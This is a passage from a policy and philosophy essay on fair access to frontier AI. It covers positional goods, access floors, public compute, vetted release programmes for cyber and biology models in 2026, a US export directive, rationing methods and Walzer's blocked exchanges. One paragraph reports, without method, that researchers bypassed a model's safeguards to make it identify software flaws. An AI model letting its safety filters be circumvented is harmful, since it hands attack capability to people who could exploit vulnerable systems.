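Domination, by contrast, depends on what the strongest can do. Buchanan and his co-authors say it would be unjust if a new communications technology gave some people advantages in national politics that were incompatible with broad and effective participation. This would be wrong even if nobody went hungry. They accept some political inequality, including the influence of unusually good leaders.

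They also point out that innovations can reduce injustice. Cheap calculators help people who are bad at arithmetic, and phone cameras help citizens hold the police to account. AI could similarly help people who can't afford a lawyer. In *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) cites a study in which law professors preferred AI answers to complex legal questions over other law professors' answers 75% of the time. Slow diffusion can therefore be unjust because it denies people a benefit they need, even if it gives nobody power over them.

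The three authors propose an international institution to speed up the spread of important innovations. It would reward companies for making innovations widely available and, where they spread too slowly, could authorise compulsory licences that compensate the owner. A licence works well for a patented drug, which another manufacturer can then make, but it would do less for a frontier model, because a competitor would also need the secret weights and enough chips to run them.

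### Is AI a positional good?

Domination and unfair competition both involve positional goods, whose value to the holder depends on how much other people have. In *Equality, Priority, and Positional Goods* (2006), the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift use education as an example. A degree helps a person get a job partly because other applicants don't have one. If everyone else gets a master's degree, someone with a bachelor's degree knows as much as before but has a worse chance of being hired.

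Some uses of AI are not positional at all. A patient who gets a clear explanation of a hospital letter benefits just as much if a richer patient has a better model. Other uses are almost purely positional. Suppose a tenant and a landlord are in court over an eviction, the merits are evenly balanced, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the agent hours that the two sides use:

chance of winning = own hours / (own hours + opponent's hours)

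If the tenant and the landlord each use 10 hours, the tenant has a 50% chance. If the landlord uses 30, her chance falls to 25%, even though her own agents are as good as before.

Many uses of AI bring a direct benefit and also an advantage over others. A student with an AI tutor understands more chemistry, and may also take a university place from someone with a worse tutor. A firm that uses AI to find flaws in its software protects its customers and also gains a lead over competitors. AI access as a whole is therefore only partly positional, and the proportion varies by use.

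Brighouse and Swift argue that positional goods weaken the levelling-down objection. If a court limited both sides to 10 hours, the tenant's chance of winning would rise from 25% to 50%, even though the landlord would lose 20 hours and she would gain none. She would be better off in absolute terms, so even someone who cares only about the worst off would have a reason to support the limit. Neither side would have to spend money trying to outdo the other.

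The same argument doesn't justify limiting everyone's AI use everywhere. A national cap of 10 hours would also stop the biologist with a thousand agents from screening drugs, and the tenant might need one of those drugs. Brighouse and Swift recognise this problem in education, where holding back the best pupils could leave everyone with worse doctors. The case for equality is strongest within a contest, and weak when one person's gain leaves nobody else worse off.

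### What a four-month delay costs

Privileged access is often temporary. Suppose a developer gives each new model to favoured customers in January and to the public in May. By May the public can do whatever those customers could do in January, so it may seem that nobody has lost much.

For a student learning statistics, this is roughly right. She gets a better tutor four months late. If every later model follows the same schedule, she stays four months behind but eventually gets to use each one. If progress speeds up, four months will mean a bigger difference in quality, but she will still learn statistics.

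The tenant is in a different position if her trial is in March. The landlord's lawyers use the new model to find a weakness in her case that her older model misses, and the court orders her out. By the time she gets the same model in May, she has lost the flat. An appeal may not help, because appeal courts often refuse to consider arguments that a litigant failed to raise at trial. A political party that loses an election in March can't rerun it in May either, and the winner may govern for years.

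A constant lag also puts the public behind in every contest, because by May the favoured customers are about to get something newer. If earlier access raises one side's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 60%, the other side will on average win four contests out of ten instead of five, for as long as the lag lasts.

Delays vary. The planned wait for GPT-6 Astra was only days, and a Mythos-class model became public in under three months, but people who need it for tasks its filters block are still waiting.

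Falling prices help the student much more than the tenant. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in March 2025 that the price of a fixed level of performance was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task, with a median of 50-fold. At the median rate, the $110,000 job of running a thousand agents for eight days would cost about $2,200 a year later. In October 2025, Epoch found that open-weight models matched the best closed models after about three months on average, though Leicht's essay put some of the developers who follow the frontier six to nine months behind it. Both Epoch estimates predate the models now on sale.

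At any of these rates, today's best AI soon becomes cheap for a small business. But the landlord can benefit from the same price cuts and can also pay for whatever AI is best by then. The advantage in a contest depends on how far apart the two sides' AI systems are at the time.

### Who would pay for a minimum share

Several writers have proposed an access floor, meaning a guaranteed minimum of AI use for everyone. In Frazier's version, the US Congress would set up an AI Access Fund, and the Treasury would negotiate bulk purchases from certified AI companies. Everyone would get a monthly allowance of tokens to spend on any certified model. His example is Maria, an imaginary restaurant owner in Texas whose free chatbot stops after five exchanges, while her landlord's lawyer and her insurance company use AI against her.

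Frazier suggests paying for the allowance with either a levy on the revenue of large frontier developers, who might pass some of it on to their customers, or part of the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises telephone and broadband connections. The cost depends heavily on the size of the allowance, which he doesn't specify. At $20 a month for each of about 340 million Americans, the programme would cost about $82 billion a year before any bulk discount. The Universal Service Fund distributes roughly $8 billion a year, so even all of it would provide only about $2 a month per person. At Anthropic's prices, $2 would buy a lot of use of its cheapest model, but would only cover the cost of having Fable 5.2 read two long research papers, without writing an answer.

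A floor therefore has to specify quality as well as quantity. It should also specify a place in the queue, because an allowance is of little use if the model is always busy when people need it. Frazier's plan at least lets people change providers, so no single company would control everyone's allowance, but the government would still decide which companies could take part.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has floated universal basic compute, which Frazier describes as giving every citizen a monthly slice of a future model, GPT-7. Frazier objects that this would leave one private company in control of the supply. Altman said in a 2024 podcast interview that people could resell their slice or donate it to something like cancer research. Currie and Gahvari note that a benefit people can resell is effectively the same as cash. Someone behind on the rent would sell, and most of the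 compute could end up with the highest bidders. The seller would have an income that rose with the price of compute, which is valuable if AI reduces wages, but she would have no more AI than before.

Public compute would instead give a government its own supply of computing power. Goodman favours compute that no company controls, and Markus Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, discusses a public option, a taxpayer-funded model that the state would offer to everyone at a reasonable fixed price. He mentions proposals for a European AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre, and thinks a project of that size could compete with private firms for talent. Keeping up with those firms would be expensive. Furendal cites an estimate of $190 million for training Google's best model of 2023, and Meta alone now invests far more than that every quarter. A government could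 run an open-weight model for far less. That model would be adequate for a hospital letter, but the tenant might face a stronger one in court.

Furendal goes further and asks whether the public should own the AI companies. Governments could nationalise them, or require them to hand over some of their profits as shares to a democratically controlled citizens' fund, with existing shareholders bearing much of the cost. One argument for public ownership is that the companies trained their models on a common inheritance of human writing and art. Critics reply that copying a text doesn't use it up. Furendal answers that the companies took this material when it was uniquely cheap, before AI-generated text began to fill the internet and undermine the income of people who write for a living. But he accepts that a basic income or a cash grant might be fair compensation, so this argument doesn't require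 public ownership.

He finds the argument from power more convincing. If a few AI companies become so important that governments can't risk upsetting them, taxing their profits won't give citizens back control, and regulation may fail because the companies can weaken it. Public owners would have a say in the companies' decisions. But public ownership might slow innovation, and nationalising American companies would give nothing to people in other countries. Ownership also doesn't guarantee access, since a citizens' fund could pay everyone a dividend from a company that still sold its best model to the highest bidder.

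| Proposal | Who pays | Who controls supply | What each person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token floor (Frazier) | Large AI developers, or an existing telecoms fund | Companies that the government certifies | A monthly allowance for any certified model |
| Universal basic compute (Altman) | Not settled; OpenAI if it gives the compute away | OpenAI | A slice of one model, to use, sell or donate |
| Public compute | Taxpayers | A government or public body | Use of a public service, free or at a fixed price |
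| Citizens' fund (Furendal) | Shareholders of AI companies | The companies, with public owners voting | A dividend or a say, but not necessarily any AI use |

### Why a floor leaves a gap at the top

The token floor and public compute would most help people who now have little or no AI. They could satisfy a defender of sufficiency, and they would prevent much of the exclusion that Buchanan and his co-authors describe. They help less in a contest. Suppose a floor gives 10 extra hours of agent time to everyone, including the landlord. The tenant now has 20 hours and the landlord 40, so her chance rises from 25% to 33%. If the landlord then buys another 20 hours, the tenant's chance falls back to 25%, even though the public has paid for 20 hours across the two of them.

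The formula exaggerates the problem if extra hours eventually stop helping. A simple eviction case has a limited number of documents to read and arguments to make. If nothing beyond 30 hours improves either side's chances, a floor of 30 hours makes the contest even, however much the landlord spends. This is a good reason to make the floor generous for routine legal and administrative problems. A floor helps less in a complicated lawsuit or a national campaign, where there is nearly always another argument to test or another voter to contact.

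More hours also can't make up for a model that the tenant isn't allowed to use. If the landlord's lawyers have the January model and her allowance covers only last year's, her agents may never find the weakness in her case, however long they work. Closing that gap would mean giving her the same model on the same day, or keeping the landlord from using it in the trial.

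## Access decided by developers and governments instead of by price

In 2026, developers chose who could use some of the strongest models, and for a few weeks the US government did too. They did this mainly because the models had become good enough at cybersecurity or biology to help criminals as well as security teams and scientists.

### The restricted models of 2026

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Attackers can use such flaws to break into systems, so Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start on repairing them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the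 Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, so ability to pay mattered little at first. Volunteer maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate scheme, but the announcement did not explain how other organisations could join.

In June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the criterion was that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. For most of the new partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need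 tools as strong as Mythos. At most one in a thousand of them had Mythos at the time.

OpenAI asked customers to apply for GPT-Rosalind, its model for biology and drug discovery, which came out on 16 April for large US customers such as Amgen and Moderna. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and limit access to approved staff. Foreign organisations had to wait until September. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says that a subscription still doesn't include the model and that the special plan for academic labs is only for US universities.

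In May, OpenAI launched Daybreak, a programme for cybersecurity teams, and wrote in OpenAI's *Daybreak* that defensive capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few". Since August, the programme has had two levels for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue gives them general models that refuse fewer security requests, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, has OpenAI's standard safeguards even for Blue members. OpenAI had delayed its release after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires Red membership and a further approval.

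### The June directive

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for affected businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

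The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says several weaker models could find the same flaws. A senior official instead blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

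On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 organisations. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency had been using the model and lost access along with everyone else. Fable users had to wait until 1 July. By then Anthropic had promised government testers early access to important new models, staff to work with and a significant amount of compute.

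Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations. Two White House offices had asked for the limit, and Sam Altman told his staff that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI did not disclose which organisations they were or what kinds, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The government cleared the model for wide release in early July, after further tests.

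In October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which has published entry requirements and now covers the Mythos models. The programme has three tiers. Defense Access is for ordinary security work, Red Team Access is for authorised attacks that test a system, and Specialized Access is for attacks that test critical infrastructure such as power grids. Glasswing's partners moved to the top tier. Individual researchers and volunteer maintainers can apply for the lowest tier, although Mythos is otherwise only for organisations.

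### Why a high bid can be a warning

Suppose a hospital would pay $20,000 to use a model that finds software flaws for a month. An extortion gang that expects to collect $2 million by attacking hospitals would pay $500,000, so an auction would give the model to the gang. The gang could still outbid the hospital in Dworkin's auction, where bidders start with equal wealth, because its bid would reflect the money it expected to take but not the harm to patients.

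Economists usually want whoever causes such harm to pay for it, through a tax or a lawsuit. This can work for a factory that pollutes a river, but not for a gang that nobody can identify or a laboratory mistake that starts an epidemic. A seller who knows that some customers could do this kind of damage has a good reason to check them first.

Vetting also gives software companies time to repair flaws, and their customers time to install the repairs, before attackers get the model. The same kind of delay hurt the tenant in the eviction case. Anthropic said in June that its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. It also said that checking and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck, so the number found overstates the gain in security.

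This is a strong argument for restricting dangerous functions, but it doesn't justify keeping people from the rest of a model. Fable's filters roughly match this distinction, although they also block some harmless requests. The June directive stopped people from using Fable even to plan a lesson. The government could reply that if users can bypass the filters, a ban on the whole model is the only safe choice. Whether that is right depends on how serious the bypass was, and the government published no evidence that would let outsiders judge.

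The argument also weakens as similar models spread. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. Danny Jenkins, the head of the security company ThreatLocker, told Nextgov that the export controls restricted only organisations that badly needed to test their systems. He was overstating, because attackers had lost Fable too. But vetting can do little to stop attackers who have an equally good open-weight model, and it still delays defenders who are waiting for approval.

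### What gatekeepers can ask for

A developer that vets its customers also gains power over them. By June, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which both sell security software, were launch partners and could use a tool that most of their competitors lacked. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which offer Anthropic's models through their cloud services, were also partners. They were sensible choices because so many people depend on their software, but outsiders couldn't tell whether business ties had also helped them get access.

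When a government decides who gets the most capable AI, a company could use its political connections to get a model that its competitors could not buy at any price. People usually worry about the reverse, that the rich will use their money to gain political influence. Both could happen here, because the company could use the model to make more money and spend some of it on keeping its political allies in office.

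Anthropic had wanted limits on military uses of its AI, and in March the Defense Department declared it a supply-chain risk after contract talks broke down. The export order came three months later. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a hands-off role in the talks to lift the order, and that people familiar with the talks thought this reduced friction. Customers' access to Fable may therefore have depended partly on how well a few people got on.

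This does not prove retaliation, since the Amazon report existed, the administration also restricted OpenAI's model, and the export controls lasted less than three weeks. But the administration sent OpenAI a request and Anthropic an order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had involved the White House early, but Anthropic says it had also worked with the government for weeks before releasing Fable. Without published standards, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies were treated differently because of their models or their relationships with the administration.

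Favouritism is also wasteful. Suppose a gatekeeper has 40 places, each worth $1 million to the company that gets it. Applicants could together spend up to $40 million on hiring lobbyists and former officials and on entertaining the gatekeeper, which economists call rent-seeking. In *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), Anne Krueger estimated that import licences and other government controls in India created prizes worth about 7% of national income, which people competed to win. An auction could raise the same $40 million, which the gatekeeper could spend on more chips. Since large companies can afford the most lobbyists, a corrupt vetting system may favour the same companies as an auction without raising the revenue.

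### Need, benefit, queues and lotteries

Hospitals, universities and immigration offices have long given out scarce places without selling them. The political theorist Jon Elster compares their methods in *Local Justice* (1992), distinguishing admission, where everyone who meets a fixed standard gets in, from selection, where applicants compete for a limited number of places. Glasswing worked by selection. The Cyber Verification Program is closer to admission, since Anthropic publishes requirements for each tier but no limit on the number of places.

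If danger is the only reason to restrict a model, its developer should admit every applicant who can use it safely. The developer needs to ration places only if something is scarce, such as chips or staff to check and monitor applicants. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Red Team Access within two weeks but says high demand is slowing reviews.

The best-known list of principles for rationing comes from medicine. *Principles for Allocation of Scarce Medical Interventions* (2009), by the bioethicists Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel, examines eight ways to decide who gets an organ or a vaccine. A hospital can treat people equally by holding a lottery or serving whoever comes first. It can favour the worst off, who may be the sickest or the youngest. It can try to save the most lives or the most years of life. Or it can favour people who are useful to others, such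 as nurses in an epidemic, or who have been useful in the past. The paper concludes that no single principle is enough and recommends a combination that leaves out "first come, first served" and "sickest first".

In *Fairness* (1990), the philosopher John Broome distinguishes a person's claim to a good, which is a duty owed to that person, from other reasons for giving it to them. A nurse may get the vaccine first because she will save other people, although she has no stronger claim to it than a baker. Broome thinks fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, a lottery at least gives each of them an equal chance. When one claim is stronger, a weighted lottery can give that person a better chance while still giving the others some chance. But a large enough benefit to others can outweigh fairness and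 justify skipping the lottery.

### Forty places for 400 applicants

Suppose a developer can give 40 of its 400 applicants access to a model that finds flaws in software. The applicants are 60 banks, 100 hospitals, 160 start-ups and 80 groups of volunteers who maintain free software, and all of them have passed the safety checks.

If the developer sells the places, the banks will probably win all 40. The volunteers will bid the least, because they give their software away.

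A queue can be unfair, because a bank may have staff who see the announcement and apply within an hour, while a volunteer with a day job may not read it until Saturday. Persad and his co-authors make the same objection to queues in medicine, which favour people who are well off and well informed.

If need means how badly an applicant would fare without the model, all 40 places might go to hospitals with old equipment and two overworked technicians. But these hospitals may be unable to do much with a list of 300 flaws, particularly if only their suppliers can repair the software. Giving priority to the sickest patients has a similar drawback, because some are too ill to benefit from treatment.

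The developer could instead try to protect the most people, much as Anthropic did in June. Suppose 15 of the volunteer projects are part of software used by hundreds of millions of people, and 25 large banks have the next most users. These 40 would get the places, and the hospitals would get none, because each serves far fewer people than a large bank. But a bank can usually refund a customer whose money is stolen, while a patient may die if an attack delays an operation. The developer therefore has to consider how badly an attack would hurt people as well as how many it would affect.

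A lottery gives every applicant a 10% chance and makes lobbying pointless. But it gives no preference to the 15 widely used projects, so there is about a one-in-five chance that none of them would get a place. A weighted lottery that gives each hospital twice the chance of any other applicant has the same weakness.

The developer could combine these methods, in the spirit of Persad and his colleagues. It could first give places to the 15 widely used projects, because repairing them would also protect most of the applicants who miss out. It could then exclude the banks, which can afford to hire human testers, and hold a lottery for the other 25 places. If each hospital has three times the weight of a start-up or a remaining volunteer group, its chance of winning a place is about 14%, compared with just under 5% for each of the others.

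| Method | Banks | Hospitals | Start-ups | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest bids | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greatest need | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Most people protected | 25 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Equal lottery, on average | 6 | 10 | 16 | 8 |
| Lottery with double weight for hospitals, on average | 5 | 16 | 13 | 6 |
| Combined method, on average | 0 | 14 | 8 | 18 |

If the numbers are roughly right, the combined method is the best of these because it uses judgement where the differences are large and obvious, and a lottery where the developer would only be guessing. The weight for hospitals is debatable, and a developer worried about attacks on the payment system should reserve a few places for the largest banks. The places would also have to include free use, because some volunteers who won the lottery would be unable to pay. Both companies already subsidise some defenders, and OpenAI has committed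 $1 billion in Daybreak access and support (Mboizi, 2026, *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*).

Elster points out that people change their behaviour to fit whatever rule an institution uses. Applicants would exaggerate their user numbers, and a start-up could enter the lottery ten times through ten subsidiaries. The developer would need to check these numbers and treat companies with the same owner as one applicant.

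### Published criteria and appeals

Published criteria let applicants see why they are likely to be rejected. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires a small testing firm without recognised credentials to have been in business for at least a year and to employ at least two certified testers before it can get Red Team Access. A six-month-old start-up can see that it falls short and can argue in public that the rule protects established firms. Companies that wanted GPT-5.6 in June had no published rule to challenge.

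Rules like this also help outsiders spot favouritism, because they can ask why a firm that clearly fails the test has access. But the rules can't remove discretion altogether. Anthropic warns that meeting the listed conditions does not guarantee approval, and it reviews every application for the top tier with the US government. Detailed criteria may also help a criminal prepare a false application. Anthropic partly addresses this by asking for evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry entry.

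Applicants have less protection after a decision. Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days, which helps if they forgot a document but not if the reviewer was biased. It can also withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI's process has been stricter, at least for some applicants. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, someone who appears to work in support wrote that the programme allowed no retries or appeals. The applicant replied that the website kept showing them a prompt to try again.

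A real appeals process would give the applicant reasons for the refusal and a reviewer who did not make the original decision. It would also have to be fast, because a hospital under cyberattack cannot wait six months for a decision. Some reasons have to stay secret, for instance if an intelligence agency suspects that an applicant is a front for a foreign government. An AI appeals body could then use special advocates, as British courts do in similar cases. These are security-cleared lawyers who can see the secret evidence and challenge it on the person's behalf.

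Anthropic asked for much of this when it was itself subject to such a decision. It said in June that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a law that sets out a transparent and fair process. A government can compel a company to obey, so it needs stricter limits than a private seller with competitors. But for a volunteer maintainer who needs the best model for finding flaws, a refusal from one of two or three developers can matter as much as a government order.

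### A duty to serve customers on equal terms

The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, like Goodman, want AI companies to serve customers without discrimination. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they describe AI as a stack of industries, with chips at the bottom, followed by cloud computing, models, and applications at the top. A few companies dominate some of the lower layers and can favour their own businesses in the layers above. Non-discrimination rules would make these companies serve similar customers on similar terms.

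A duty to serve the public still allows vetting. A railway with such a duty could refuse badly packed explosives, but it could not refuse a farmer's wheat just because he competed with the railway's owner. An AI developer could likewise turn away an applicant with poor security, provided it turned away others with the same problem.

A non-discrimination rule would matter in Anthropic's own security business. Enterprise customers can use Claude Security, its code-scanning product that runs on Mythos 5.2, without verification. A competitor that wants to sell a scanner built on Mythos has to join the verification programme and then get separate approval for the product. The competitor's customers may not direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic may have a good safety reason for the difference, since it can monitor its own product more closely. Under the rule, it would have to demonstrate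 that reason or offer the same terms to competitors with equally good safeguards. Narechania and Sitaraman also discuss structural separation, a stricter approach that could bar a company that sells a model from competing with the businesses that depend on it.

Equal terms would not help a hospital that cannot afford the price, create a 41st place, or bind a government that overrides the developer, as the US government did in June. Binding a government would take a separate law with published standards for when officials can restrict a model and whom they may exempt.

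The duty also would not prevent political uses of AI, because a lobbying firm that paid the standard price and passed the same checks as everyone else would be entitled to the same model.

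## The argument that some goods must not buy others

Anyone who wants to stop the lobbying firm from using its AI to influence legislation needs a reason that doesn't depend on how the firm got the AI. The American political theorist Michael Walzer offered one in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). He argued that someone can gain an advantage fairly in one area of life and still have no right to turn it into an advantage in another.

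### From social meanings to complex equality

Walzer starts from the idea that people create goods together and come to share an understanding of what each good is for, which he calls its social meaning. Bread can be food, the body of Christ or a means of hospitality, as Reiner (2025) notes in *Walzer and Justice*, a collection of essays reassessing the theory after forty years.

A good's meaning then determines who should get it. If medical care exists to treat illness, it should go to the sick. If a literary prize exists to honour the best novel, the judges shouldn't give it to the richest author. Each such principle applies only within its own area of life, which Walzer calls a sphere. He therefore thinks Rawls was mistaken to look for one formula that covers all goods.

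Inequality within a sphere doesn't trouble Walzer much. A few brilliant novelists could win every prize for a decade without wronging anyone. He calls this monopoly and distinguishes it from dominance. A good is dominant if the people who have it can use it to get many other goods, as the novelists could if a prize also brought them shorter hospital queues and lighter prison sentences. Walzer calls it tyranny to convert one good into an unrelated one, because doing so invades a sphere in which other people have the better claim.

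If a regulator split the leading AI developers into twenty competing firms, there would be less monopoly, but AI could be just as dominant as before. The landlord in the eviction case could still buy a better model than the tenant from any of the twenty.

Many egalitarians would instead share out the dominant good equally. Walzer calls this simple equality and doubts that it would last, because people who start with the same amount of money would soon have different amounts after making different choices. Keeping their shares equal would take constant government intervention, and he fears that control of the state would then become the dominant good. The philosopher Richard Arneson, in an essay reposted in 2016 as *On complex equality*, objects that Walzer's simple equality combines two separate ideas, that everyone has equal purchasing power and that everything is for sale. A country could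 give people equal incomes and still forbid them to sell their votes. It could likewise guarantee everyone a share of AI and restrict its use.

Walzer's ideal is complex equality, in which nobody receives a good merely because they have another, without regard to what the good they receive means. Suppose a society has four spheres: wealth, education, public honour and political influence. If success in one had no connection with success in another, only one person in 10,000 would be in the top tenth of all four. If wealth bought the other three, one in ten would be.

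Walzer expects the first kind of society to be fairly equal overall because people have different talents, such as memory, endurance, psychological insight, artistic creativity and physical strength, and the same people are unlikely to have the most of all of them. He admits that this is a wager. Frontier AI makes it riskier, because a person can now buy a good deal of memory, endurance and creativity with one subscription. Someone with the best agents could produce a winning scholarship essay, grant proposal and campaign speech without bribing anyone, and the judges would have used the right criterion each time. Walzer's rule clearly forbids buying a scholarship, but it is much less clear whether the rule also covers paying for help with the application.

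### Why political power is not for sale

During the American Civil War, a man drafted into the Union army could pay $300, about a year's wages for a labourer, to avoid serving. People rioted against the draft in New York in July 1863. Congress abolished most of these payments a year later, although men could still hire substitutes. Walzer uses the episode to introduce blocked exchanges, trades that a society's laws or customs forbid.

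He lists fourteen things that money cannot or should not buy in the United States. The list begins with human beings, political power and influence, and criminal justice, followed by the freedoms of speech, press, religion and assembly, the right to marry and have children, and the right to leave the country. Nobody may buy exemption from military service or jury duty, or a political office. The list also includes police protection and basic schooling, and "desperate exchanges", such as work for less than the minimum wage. The last four entries are prizes and honours, divine grace, love and friendship, and criminal services such as murder for hire.

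Walzer's list includes criminal justice because nobody may bribe a judge, and also because he thinks the community must provide a defence lawyer for anyone who can't afford one. If AI becomes a normal part of a competent defence, the same reasoning would entitle poor defendants to AI as well.

Political power is on the list because citizens may not sell their votes and officials may not sell their decisions. Walzer thinks that in a democracy people should gain power by persuading other citizens. They should bring only their arguments to the political forum and leave their weapons, wallets, titles and degrees outside. He sees nothing wrong with persuasive politicians having more power than other people, since persuasion belongs to the political sphere.

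Another reason he wants to protect this sphere is that governments enforce the boundaries between all the others. A rich man who buys his way into a good hospital has broken one boundary, but if he buys control of the legislature, he can rewrite the rules for hospitals, schools and courts.

The rule applies in the other direction too. An official who uses public office to get a restricted model for a friend's company converts political power into a commercial advantage, which Walzer would also call tyranny.

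It is harder to say whether an AI agent belongs with the wallets or with the arguments. A citizen who brings a speech that her agents tested on 10,000 simulated voters has, in one sense, brought only an argument. Walzer's remarks on free speech help somewhat. He says talking, meeting and many forms of publishing are cheap. Reaching a large audience quickly is expensive, but he treats that as a question of influence and power, not freedom. On this reading, using an agent to help write a speech is part of the freedom to speak, while using a thousand agents to deliver it privately to every voter in the district is purchased power.

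### Who decides what AI is for?

Ronald Dworkin, who devised the island auction, attacked the idea of shared meanings in *To Each His Own*, his 1983 review for The New York Review of Books. If Americans agreed on what medical care was for, he argued, they wouldn't be arguing about who should get it. Taxes pay for some care for the old and the poor, while the middle classes buy much better care. Both practices are part of what medicine means in the United States, so we can't tell from its meaning which should change.

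Walzer replied in a letter that The New York Review of Books printed that July. He wrote that people from very different cultures may have no shared meaning to appeal to, and then they have to negotiate. But people within a tradition can also disagree, much as judges disagree about a body of law they all accept. He thought that some interpretations of a society's moral life are deeper and more complete than others, just as some interpretations of the law are.

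Dworkin answered that this left the problem unsolved, because American practice can be interpreted in different ways. It could show that medicine should be distributed by the market, with some inconsistent exceptions, or by need, with some lapses in favour of the rich. It could also show that combining the two is itself the principle. Dworkin said that to choose between these interpretations, people have to ask which arrangement would be most just, which is not a question about conventions.

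Reiner defends Walzer's reasoning about medicine. Walzer began with the premise, which most Americans accept, that a long and healthy life is important, and inferred that care should go to those who need it. Opponents have to reject the premise or show that selling care is compatible with it. This is a better argument than Dworkin allowed, but many Americans do think the two are compatible, and they can point to the treatments that private money has paid for.

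The problem is worse for AI, which has had only a few years to acquire a meaning. The free and paid plans suggest a commodity with free samples. O'Malley's comparison with smartphones suggests a necessity that some people get too little of. The vetting of Mythos suggests a dangerous tool that only approved users should hold. Each description fits some of what developers do, and current practice does not show which is correct. Walzer argued that once public money supports hospitals and medical research, the services must be equally available to every citizen. The same argument could be made about AI models that depend on publicly funded science. But Dworkin's reply would apply again, because a country does not promise everyone all of something by paying for part of it.

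Political power has a more settled meaning than AI does. People who disagree about most other things agree that votes and verdicts should not be sold. Walzer's argument is therefore much stronger if it starts from what political power is for, without assuming a purpose for AI.

Even then it covers only part of the problem. Dworkin pointed out that money mostly influences American politics by paying for television time, and that people disagree deeply about whether to limit this. Some think money shouldn't buy office, and others think limits violate free speech and property rights. An AI-run campaign is closer to television time than to a bribe, so agreeing that nobody may buy votes doesn't settle whether anybody may buy such a campaign, which depends on what political equality requires.

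### Banning the purchase or banning the use

A rich person can buy AI and then use it to gain political influence. A government could forbid the purchase, or allow it but forbid using the AI in politics. Walzer's term "blocked exchange" covers both approaches, and people often switch from one to the other without noticing.

Most governments ban the purchase of human organs because they object to the trade itself. In chess, by contrast, anyone may buy a program that can beat the world champion, but players may not consult it during a tournament game. Few people, if any, think that protecting tournaments requires taking the program away from people who use it to practise.

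A purchase ban makes sense if a product has few legitimate uses or if a single misuse is catastrophic. Suppose 1,000 customers want a model and ten of them would misuse it. A ban on sales stops all ten but also prevents 990 harmless uses. A rule against misuse that catches half of the offenders stops five and leaves the other customers alone. The ban stops five more misuses than the rule, so it is better only if one misuse does more harm than 198 harmless uses do good. That could easily be true of a model that helps people make biological weapons, but it is very unlikely to be true of a general model that some customers use to write political leaflets.

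For AI in politics, restricting uses is therefore generally better than banning purchases, because the same model also screens drugs, explains hospital letters and writes software. Fable's filters already work this way for cybersecurity and biology. But a political campaign has no equivalent of the chess arbiter who can search players for phones, and a rule against a use that is impossible to detect may do little. A purchase ban could then be justified for specialised products, such as a service that invents citizens and sends letters to Congress in their names.

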